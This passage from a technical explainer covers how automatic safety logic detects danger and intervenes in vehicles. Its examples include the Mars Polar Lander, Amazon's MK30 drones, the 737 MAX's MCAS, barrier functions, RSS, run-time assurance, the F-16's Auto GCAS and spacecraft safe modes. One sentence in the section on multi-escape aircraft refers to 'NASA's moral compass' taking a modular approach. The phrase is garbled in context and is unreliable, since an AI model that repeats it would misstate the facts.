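3. About a minute later, the radar detected that the lander was 40 metres up. The software checked for sensors that were stuck on, but by then the sensor was reading correctly and passed the check.
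4. The software now had a true flag, a healthy sensor and permission to act, so it shut down the engines.
5. The lander, already descending at 13 metres per second, fell the remaining 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

The software treated two contact readings at any time since the monitor had started as touchdown, on the false assumption that only the ground could produce them. JPL's engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce a false signal, and the software was meant to ignore it, but the written requirement did not describe the signal.

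Requiring more consecutive readings before accepting a touchdown would have been a poor solution. In tests, the average false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A 33-millisecond signal can cover four readings, so the software would have needed at least five in a row to rule it out. After a real touchdown, five readings would have taken 40 to 50 milliseconds, leaving almost no time to stop the engines.

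The cross-checks failed for different reasons. The sensor check examined the current reading, while the shutdown decision used an old one. The radar reading was strong evidence that the lander was still in the air, since even in free fall it would have needed more than two seconds to reach the ground, but the software used that reading only to decide when to start trusting the leg sensors. Shutting down too early or too late could destroy the lander, so C and L were about equal and shutdown should have required p to be above roughly 50%, but at 40 metres p was practically zero.

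Engineers and reviewers missed several chances to catch the mistake. The system requirements prohibited the software from using the touchdown data until the lander was near the surface, but the more detailed software requirements omitted this rule, so nobody tested for it. Because of problems on earlier missions, a separate requirement had the software start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the computer's workload steady. As a result, the software was already reading them when the legs unfolded. Warwick, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported that the sensors were wired incorrectly during a test that might have revealed the problem, and that the team did not repeat the test with the right wiring. After JPL lost another Mars probe in September 1999, a group of more than 50 senior experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways the landing could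 fail, but they were satisfied with the manufacturer's account of the software and its testing.

Engineers on the next lander project, planned for 2001, fixed the logic by adding one line that resets the flag to "false" at every reading, before the software examines the latest two. This removes the false alarm. A real touchdown keeps the sensor on, so the lander would still detect it just as quickly. NASA cancelled the 2001 landing before it could try the fix.

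The diagnosis is probable but not certain. The lander sent no data during its descent, because the project had decided to spend money only on what directly helped it land. The board relied on ground tests, including two in which engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander in a chamber at Martian temperatures. Both produced a signal that would have shut down the engines. The board had little doubt about the cause, but SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* stresses that no flight data confirm it. Other possibilities include a loss of control during descent and the parachute landing on top of the lander.

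### Amazon's MK30 delivery drones

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers four minutes apart, at heights of 66 and 56 metres over a test range in Oregon. According to Claims Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg report, *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, led the software to treat the drones as having landed.

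RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record, gives the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. This supports Bloomberg's account of a false height reading. Bloomberg, which had seen NTSB documents, also reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. However, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The update is therefore a better-supported explanation than the weather.

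The MK30 treated a low height reading as a sign that it had landed, but a drone in the air could also give a reading that low. A persistence counter, which requires a reading to repeat before the system acts on it, can remove brief, random errors. However, two failures within four minutes suggest a shared cause. Amazon has declined to explain how its height sensing works, so it's unclear whether the MK30 had a counter or how long the false readings lasted.

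Checking the lidar against other sensors might have done more. The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two prongs, agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone would not have confirmed a landing. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. It hasn't said why, but the new model drops parcels from about 4 metres and no longer needs to land in customers' gardens.

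Amazon called it "irresponsible" to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes, and said that the MK30 had other ways to do the prongs' job. Amazon is right that contact sensors can fail too, as Mars Polar Lander's probably did. But those other ways did not stop a false height reading from shutting down the motors, and the old system's vote, as described, would have blocked that error.

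Amazon paused drone deliveries in January 2025. It said it did so mainly because dust around Phoenix, Arizona, could in very rare cases give the drone a wrong height, rather than because of the crashes. In March, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to how the drone senses height. Amazon told Bloomberg that the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident. If the added inputs are also optical, dust could mislead them all at once, so whether the inputs work in different ways matters more than how many there are.

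### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) can move the controls without a command from the pilots. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's large engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, changed how it handled at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

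The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one of them on any flight. It therefore took a high reading from that sensor to mean a high angle of attack. The designers assumed that if the reading was wrong, the pilots would quickly recognise and correct what MCAS did.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high from the start. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they released them. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one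 read about 15. MCAS again pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

A persistence check could not have helped, because the false readings lasted for minutes. A cross-check against the second sensor, which was already on board, could have. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about the pilots' reactions had made a single sensor seem acceptable, and that the design met the certification rules on that basis. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and height displays disagree, so the pilots had several problems at once. Boeing had underestimated the formula's C, the harm from a false alarm. It had also increased that harm during development by raising the stabiliser movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

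The FAA approved a revised design in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The difference was about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one. MCAS also activates only once each time the angle becomes high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

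With only two sensors, the software cannot tell which one is wrong when they disagree, so it disables MCAS. This makes a miss more likely, because a faulty sensor now disables MCAS even when the angle of attack really is high. The change is reasonable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the loss from a miss (L) is fairly small, while the crashes showed that the harm from a false alarm (C) could be hundreds of lives.

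### When the response causes the loss

All of these vehicles could still fly when automatic logic intervened. Software shut down the drones' working motors and, if the board is right, Mars Polar Lander's working engines. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely in Jakarta. Other failures contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. Without MCAS, though, a false angle reading would have given the pilots misleading warnings and displays but would not have kept pushing the nose down.

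Designers can limit the harm from a false alarm by making the response reversible. Mars Polar Lander had no such protection. Its touchdown monitor shut itself down after ordering the engines to stop, so it could not have detected that the lander was falling. MCAS was reversible, but it lacked the limit on repetition that JPL builds into most of its responses. The same false reading triggered each activation, and the pilots had to undo it each time.

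A shutdown command from a person can cause the same problem. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch examined the loss of a Phoenix Wings Orca drone that took off while a second pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm". Disarming is a sensible precaution on the ground, but when the drone came within range of that controller, a software bug allowed the setting to cut power to the motors at a height of 60 metres and disable the emergency parachute.

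The evidence required to trigger a response should depend on where the vehicle is, because the risk of responding wrongly changes with height. An aircraft that deploys full reverse thrust at 1,000 metres may crash, while one that does so half a metre above the runway may only land hard. Two designs used fixed rules despite this difference. Mars Polar Lander accepted a signal from any one leg and probably registered a landing that had not happened. The A320 at Warsaw required weight on both main legs and took nine seconds to detect a real landing, so requiring more evidence before every response would not solve the problem. A sensor other than the one in doubt should establish the vehicle's position.

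## Detecting danger by predicting where the vehicle will go

A vehicle can be certain to crash while every sensor reading is still within its limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken a rule against touching the wall, but even braking hard, at 8 m/s², it would need about 125 metres to stop. Many designers therefore define a state as dangerous if no available action can avoid harm.

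### Safe sets and control barrier functions

The safe set contains the states from which some available action can still keep the system out of harm. Suppose a car is d metres from a wall, approaches it at speed v and can brake at no more than a. It needs v²/2a metres to stop, so its spare distance is

h(x) = d − v²/2a,

where x is the state, here the distance and the speed together. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. A car 50 metres away at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² has 25 metres to spare. On ice, the same car might manage only 2 m/s² and need 100 metres, so the same position and speed would lie well outside the safe set.

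A system that waits until h reaches zero then has to brake as hard as it can. A control barrier function lets it intervene earlier and more gently. The barrier function is h, and the system allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when it is small, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. It follows that h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so a system that starts inside the safe set stays inside.

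For the car, with u as its acceleration, the condition works out as

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s, with brakes that can manage 8 m/s², this gives the following limits.

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed, α = 0.5 | Highest acceleration allowed, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 m | −3 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | −6 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

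Suppose the mission function commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². With α = 1, the filter passes the command on at 50 metres, but at 35 metres it brakes at 4 m/s². With α = 0.5, it is already braking at 50 metres. In each case the filter picks the permitted command closest to the original one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this produces smoother control than switching between normal driving and full braking, which passengers would find abrupt and which can wear out the machinery. The filter also takes more computing than such a switch.

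The guarantee fails if the vehicle ever reaches a state in which no available command satisfies the condition. That can't happen here, because full braking keeps h constant. It could happen if an engineer used the plain distance, h = d, instead. With α = 1, a car 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s would just satisfy the condition, but to keep satisfying it the car would have to slow at 20 m/s², far beyond what its brakes can do. The main difficulty is therefore finding a suitable h.

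### Computing a safe set

The car has a simple formula for h because it moves in a straight line towards a fixed wall. For other vehicles, engineers can use reachability analysis, which works out the states that lead to harm whatever the system does. Let l(x) be the present margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative value for a collision. The analysis looks for a function V that satisfies

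V(x) = min( l(x), the highest V that any action can reach at the next step ).

V(x) is the smallest margin the vehicle will have from state x onward if it acts as well as it can. The safe set is every state with V(x) ≥ 0. To find V, a computer starts with V = l and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing.

Suppose a car is 2 metres from a wall and travelling at 3 m/s. In each one-second step, it can cut its speed by 1 m/s and then move at the new speed. Its present margin is 2 metres. If it brakes, the first step slows it to 2 m/s and brings it to the wall, so V is 0 after one pass of the calculation. The second step slows it to 1 m/s and puts it a metre past the wall, so V is −1 after two passes. The car therefore cannot avoid the wall even if it brakes immediately. If wind or other vehicles could reduce the margin, the calculation also assumes their worst possible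 effect at each step.

The computer needs a value for every state, which becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 possible values for each variable, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 combinations. An aircraft's position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation are 12 variables in total, which give 10²⁴ combinations, too many for any computer to store. Hobbs and colleagues note that other ways of finding safe sets in advance also scale poorly, and that the sets they produce may be much smaller than the largest possible one. A vehicle confined to one of these smaller sets would stop or turn away unnecessarily.

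Designers can reduce computation by choosing an escape manoeuvre in advance and having the system simulate it during operation. The system treats the present state as safe if the manoeuvre would keep the vehicle out of harm and end somewhere it can remain. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle over clear ground, and a spacecraft can enter a harmless orbit. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a 50 kg spacecraft that approached another spacecraft using thrusters limited to 0.5 newtons. At that thrust, it would need 50 metres to stop from 1 m/s. A safety filter let the main controller continue only while the filter could still find a route to an orbit that needed no further thrust and kept a safe distance from the other spacecraft.

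This method misses states from which only some other manoeuvre would work, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run. It can also be combined with barrier functions. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) derives a closed-form solution for barrier functions that rely on a backup manoeuvre, so the vehicle can evaluate a formula instead of running an optimiser.

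### Following distance on the road

A wall stays where it is, but a driverless car has to predict what other drivers will do. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of explicit assumptions for this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

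d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the least the rear car will brake once it reacts.
- b_f is the most the front car might brake.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. If both cars start at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car reaches 21.5 m/s by the time it starts to brake.

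| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel while reacting | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| Rear car's travel while braking | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| Front car's travel while braking | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Required gap | 43.2 m | 23.9 m |

A car following at 30 metres is in danger under the left-hand assumption but safe under the right-hand one, even in the same situation. If every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap, a lane carries about 1,510 cars an hour under the first assumption and 2,540 under the second. But if a car keeps the 23.9-metre gap and can then brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at about 12 m/s.

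When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the rear car to brake at b_r or harder after the reaction time. The model has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules. If only one car follows them, it is guaranteed only not to cause an accident.

Critics object that this protects the manufacturer from blame more than it protects anyone from injury. Mobileye replies that no car can guarantee that it will never be hit. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident that somebody else causes, if it can do so without causing another. This is a fair answer about what a guarantee can cover, but avoiding blame can still conflict with reducing injury. In nuTonomy's experiment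 with two oncoming vehicles, ranking fault first led to a faster impact.

Choosing the values to assume is harder. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how slopes, curves and slippery surfaces affect braking. If a car assumed that it was on ice and could brake at only 1 m/s², but that the car ahead was on a dry road, it would need a gap of about 216 metres. One remedy is to divide the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to work, into narrower sets of conditions, each with its own values. The car then has to detect which set it is in, and if it misjudges whether the road is icy, it will also misjudge the safe distance. The standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the kinds of assumptions such models should make about other road users, but doesn't specify the values.

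The formula also treats the measured speeds as correct. In the 4 m/s² case, a rear car that underestimates its own speed by 1 m/s keeps a gap about 6 metres too short. Developers can add a margin to compensate, which lengthens every gap.

Even accurate values can give a wrong result if designers adapt the formula carelessly. The formula compares where the two vehicles stop, which is enough only while b_r is no larger than b_f. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry at 20 m/s, and the designers decide that the lorry can brake at no more than 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 27.4 metres, but the car closes 28.7 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so it hits the lorry while both are still moving.

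### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, when the trusted monitor predicts danger, it hands control to a trusted backup. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 proposal called the Simplex architecture, which a later paper summed up as "using simplicity to control complexity".

This approach is appealing because it is hard to show that complex software is safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. No test programme can fly long enough to demonstrate that for a neural network. Engineers can instead analyse a monitor and a fixed manoeuvre, which are small enough to check, and the analysis remains valid when developers replace the complex function.

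The ASTM F3269 standard divides such a system into five parts. The complex function flies the mission. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which function controls the aircraft, and a recovery function returns the aircraft to a safe state or keeps it there. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, designers set the permitted range of operation.

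1. They list the conditions in which they want the complex function to work, such as a range of speeds.
2. For each condition, they check that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and that a recovery function can cope with it.
3. Where either is missing, they develop it or forbid the aircraft to operate there.

The trigger must also leave the recovery function enough room to work. Neogi, Young and Dill add in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that designers must be able to state clearly what the monitor should watch for, and must assure the monitor to a higher level than the function it watches.

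The program that plans the backup route doesn't always have to be verified. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which an unverified program, even a neural network, proposes escape routes. A trusted monitor simulates each proposal and stores it only if it ends safely. If the program later fails to find an acceptable route, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. Safety then depends on the simulation, so an error in its model of the vehicle can invalidate the guarantee.

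Designers must also decide when the backup should return control. Some systems return it as soon as the vehicle is back inside the boundary, which can cause rapid switching back and forth. Others keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human operator deciding to switch back.

### How Auto GCAS works

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies run-time assurance to a human pilot, who takes the place of the complex function. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, the US Air Force's term for a pilot flying a working aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Six earlier warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots couldn't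 respond to warnings, and the systems so often warned too early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

Auto GCAS works in five steps.

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. Satellite navigation and motion sensors locate the aircraft on it.
2. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre now. The manoeuvre is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g.
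3. It scans the map ahead and builds a profile of the highest points.
4. If the predicted recovery would touch that profile, including a safety buffer, the system takes control. Before it does, arrowheads converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds.
5. When the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

In the second step, the system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up, rather than if it kept diving. An aircraft pointing straight at a mountain is still in the safe set as long as the pull-up would clear it, so the pilot can continue a low attack run.

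A fixed minimum height would not work as well. If an F-16 diving at 400 knots pulls out along a circular arc at 4 g after subtracting gravity, it loses roughly 145 metres from a 30-degree dive and 540 metres from a 60-degree one. A 300-metre floor would interrupt the shallow dive too early and the steep one too late. The F-22's version nevertheless uses a floor that the pilot sets, which Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes as a static "line in the sky".

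To decide how late the F-16 system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. For each pull-up, they measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers set the limit at 1.5 seconds because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a later automatic recovery would not be a nuisance. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the system takes over with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. In the 60-degree dive above, that is 45 to 143 metres of height.

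In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A conscious pilot can add to the automatic recovery. One of the first pilots the system saved pulled 7 g and levelled out about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have on its own.

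### Why avoiding collisions comes last

Auto GCAS has three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* gives the Air Force's definitions. Doing no harm means the system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the aircraft's or the pilot's limits, or put either in danger. Not interfering means it must let the pilot fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation, and must act only when necessary to prevent a collision.

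The order ranks conditions for taking control, not the value of the pilot's life, though it may seem backwards for a system that exists to prevent collisions. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore switches itself off when a system it depends on has failed, whereas the original MCAS acted on a single faulty sensor. It also does not intervene during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a collision, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to complete the manoeuvre. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions for other aircraft, states the principle that the system does nothing if it can't be sure that it is helping.

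The second requirement comes from how pilots behave. In a study during the system's development, one pilot expected that a single false fly-up, an automatic pull-up with no danger present, would probably make pilots switch the system off. The cost C of a false alarm in the earlier trigger formula therefore includes every later crash that the system could have prevented, which justifies a much later trigger than one wasted manoeuvre would. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where a false alarm causes a short wait and a miss can injure somebody.

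The drawback of this order is that a pilot whose navigation system fails loses protection when it might be needed most. Pilots can also choose settings that shrink the safety buffers for very low flying or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust in the system, so pilots might have used the system less overall without it.

### Tests and saves

Engineers had a working version of Auto GCAS by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of a study of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel, pilot and physician, found that the study had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. With the hours added, most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft turned out to come from pilots reacting too slowly or not at all, rather than from combat or mechanical failure.

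The tests that followed ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If the fly-ups were independent, this gives 95% confidence that the failure rate under test conditions was below about 0.18%. The tests are weaker evidence about false alarms, since the pilots were deliberately flying at the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain.

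F-16 squadrons began using the system in September 2014. The latest count comes from Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2 December 2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures, while the Air Force Research Laboratory lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 pilots over the F-16's remaining service life.

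Counting saves requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. For the F-22, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin counts one. In one disputed case, in 2016, a disoriented pilot descending over the Gulf of Mexico heard the alert at 1,540 feet and recovered without the automatic manoeuvre. The Safety Center counted this as a save because, without the alert, the pilot would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water.

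The number of crashes is better evidence because it doesn't depend on such judgements. FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s had no controlled-flight-into-terrain accidents for more than eight years after the system was installed. Six warning systems had failed to change the accident rate, so automatic control probably accounts for most of the improvement.

The Israeli air force will install the system on its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to Super Hornets and Growlers. The US Air Force is also expanding and upgrading the F-16 version, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

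### Aircraft that need several escapes

Auto GCAS can rely on one manoeuvre, a pull-up, because a fighter has a powerful engine. A loaded transport aircraft may be unable to climb over a mountain that it could easily turn away from. On such an aircraft, a system that simulated only a pull-up would treat much of a valley as dangerous.

In *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, Trombetta (2016) tested a version for such aircraft that predicts three or five escape paths at once. While at least one path is clear, the system does nothing. When all of them lead to a collision, it flies the one that would take longest to hit the ground. The system predicts each path with a safety margin in time and acts before the margin runs out, while it can still avoid a collision.

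Trombetta's team flew the algorithm on a Learjet against simulated terrain and compared its choices with mathematically optimal escapes. Three paths gave acceptable protection, as long as each included a climb. Trombetta also recommended that the system keep checking the terrain during the escape, because the aircraft did not always follow the predicted path closely in the tests.

Avoiding other aircraft is harder because they move. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, a companion to Auto GCAS, chooses among nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down and holding the present course. During training flights, the aircraft exchange their predicted escapes by radio and agree on a combination that keeps them apart. A later system combines this with Auto GCAS so that an aircraft avoiding another one does not dive into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues say that an integrated system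 finds better escapes than separate monitors can, but greatly increases cost and development time. NASA's moral compass takes the modular approach, using separate monitors.

### Hazards other than collision

Neogi and colleagues list several small-drone hazards that cannot be checked against a terrain map. The drone may leave its permitted airspace, lose control, or lose communications, navigation or power. The safety function can return the drone to its base, land it at a prepared or unprepared site, hold it in position or end the flight immediately. NASA's test system uses a table written in advance to choose among the available responses, which makes its behaviour predictable.

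The table has to cover combinations of hazards. Neogi and colleagues compare a response that reduces a possible fatal accident to a less serious one with a response that reduces the total risk by more but leaves deaths possible. They warn against choosing the second just for its lower total risk. A response can also become unavailable. Returning to base is a good response to a navigation problem unless the battery will run out on the way, so the monitor has to predict the drone's battery level as well as its position.

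Some failures are difficult to express as a formula. A robot arm lifting an open bag can spill the contents without hitting anything, and no simple distance measures how close it is to a spill. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot learn the safe set from camera images. Their method keeps the structure of reachability analysis but learns each part of it.

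1. A neural network called a world model learns to compress camera images into a short list of numbers and to predict how the list changes after each action.
2. A classifier learns from labelled examples which lists correspond to a failure, such as a spill. Its output serves as the margin l.
3. Another network learns V, the worst margin that the robot will meet if it acts as well as it can.
4. During operation, the filter replaces a proposed action if its predicted result has too low a value of V.

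In experiments on a real robot arm, the filter helped prevent spills and stopped the arm from toppling nearby objects, including when a person was steering it. Unlike a collision penalty, which is applied during training, the filter can be added to a control program that somebody else has already trained.

The network estimates V from examples, so it doesn't need the impossibly large table of 10²⁴ states. But the estimate can be wrong, so the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. The robot also learns only the failures that people have labelled. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that latent safety filters can confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. Their version measures the uncertainty in the world model's predictions and treats high uncertainty as a hazard. This makes the robot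 avoid some harmless actions because it hasn't seen them before, so designers again have to choose a threshold that balances false alarms against missed dangers.

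## Safe modes for spacecraft, drones and submersibles

A spacecraft's fallback response must leave it in a state that it can hold until engineers on Earth have worked out what went wrong, which may take days. An Auto GCAS recovery, by contrast, lasts seconds before the pilot flies on. *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to JPL's design practice, gives two weeks as the usual waiting time for a spacecraft. Under its guidance, a spacecraft responds by itself only if something must happen within two weeks of detecting the failure, or if a response from the ground isn't practical. Engineers on the ground handle everything else. They also diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation, even when it has dealt with the immediate danger by itself.

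### What a spacecraft does in safe mode

Most JPL spacecraft have a general-purpose safe mode for faults that need a human diagnosis. As Morgan describes it, the spacecraft typically takes these steps:

1. It stops the stored sequence of commands that it is carrying out.
2. It sheds loads, which means turning off instruments and anything else it doesn't need to survive.
3. It turns to an attitude, or orientation in space, that keeps its temperatures within limits. A solar-powered spacecraft must also keep enough light on its panels.
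4. It switches to a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam needs less accurate pointing.
5. It transmits data about its condition and waits for commands.

A severe loss of power would shut down the main computer before it could do any of this. The power electronics therefore acted first on Cassini, which ran on three radioisotope generators. If the voltage stayed too low for a set time, they isolated all three generators, shed the non-essential loads, restored the voltage and restarted the essential equipment, including the computer. The computer then checked the generators, reconnected the healthy ones and ran the ordinary safe mode.

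*Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) defines safe mode as a state in which the spacecraft takes in enough power, its temperatures are stable, and operators can command it. These conditions all depend on the spacecraft's attitude, so one attitude has to satisfy all three. Turning the solar panels to face the Sun may overheat some other part or point the antenna away from Earth.

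When the conditions conflict, JPL puts the safety of the hardware first, receiving commands second and transmitting data third. Putting receiving before transmitting makes sense because engineers can send commands to repair a spacecraft that can't transmit, but can only monitor one that can't receive.

The conflict between pointing at the Sun and pointing at Earth is smaller far from the Sun. Seen from Saturn, Earth is never more than about 6 degrees from the Sun, and Cassini's response to a loss of contact began by pointing its main antenna at the Sun. New Horizons, which NASA sent to Pluto, has two safe modes. One uses trajectories stored on board to point the antenna at Earth. The other, used if those trajectories are invalid, relies on a Sun sensor to point the spacecraft at the Sun, where it can still receive commands through an antenna with a wider beam.

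JPL also requires that entering a fault response by mistake not endanger the spacecraft or the mission. A false alarm then results only in missed work while the ground team investigates.

### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

Interplanetary spacecraft enter safe mode often enough that mission planners have to allow for it. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, analysed 240 safe mode entries by 21 spacecraft. The two fitted curves give a chance of about 80% that a spacecraft will enter safe mode within 400 days of its last entry or the start of its mission. By one of the curves, half of these intervals are shorter than about 140 days.

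The fitted parameters for the same kind of curve imply that half of the spacecraft return to normal operation in a little over two days and three-quarters in about four, although Pujari's text gives three days for three-quarters.

The database sorts the causes of safe-mode entries into environment, hardware, software, operations and unknown. The mix varies with a mission's size and destination, so designers can't assume the next mission will have the same problems as the last. The analysis assumes that one entry never leads to another, which may not be realistic.

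A few days' pause matters little to a coasting spacecraft but more to one with electric thrusters, which push so weakly that they must run for weeks or months at a time. Pujari simulated a proposed six-year Mars mission of this kind. In 99.7% of the runs, the spacecraft lost no more than about 82 to 85 days to safe mode, depending on the statistical model. A pause during certain periods of thrust can delay arrival by more than the length of the pause.

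### When stopping loses the mission

A spacecraft arriving at a planet must fire its engine at the right time to slow down, or it will fly past. JPL calls such moments critical events and requires the spacecraft to put completing them ahead of its own safety. JPL normally prohibits harmful false alarms, but during a critical event avoiding them is only a goal.

The earlier threshold C/L, the cost of responding divided by the loss from a miss, explains the change. Suppose a flyby is worth 900 units and everything the spacecraft does afterwards is worth 100, so L is 1,000. During the cruise, C is perhaps 1 unit and the threshold is 0.1%, as in the earlier example. During the flyby, stopping would forfeit the 900 units, so the threshold rises to 90%.

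Japan's Akatsuki probe went into safe mode while trying to enter orbit around Venus in 2010 and missed the planet. Schulte (2018), in *A State Machine Architecture for Aerospace Vehicle Fault Protection*, uses the case to argue that spacecraft need to keep operating despite faults during such maneuvers. Akatsuki's main engine had also malfunctioned, though, so continuing the maneuver might not have put it in orbit either.

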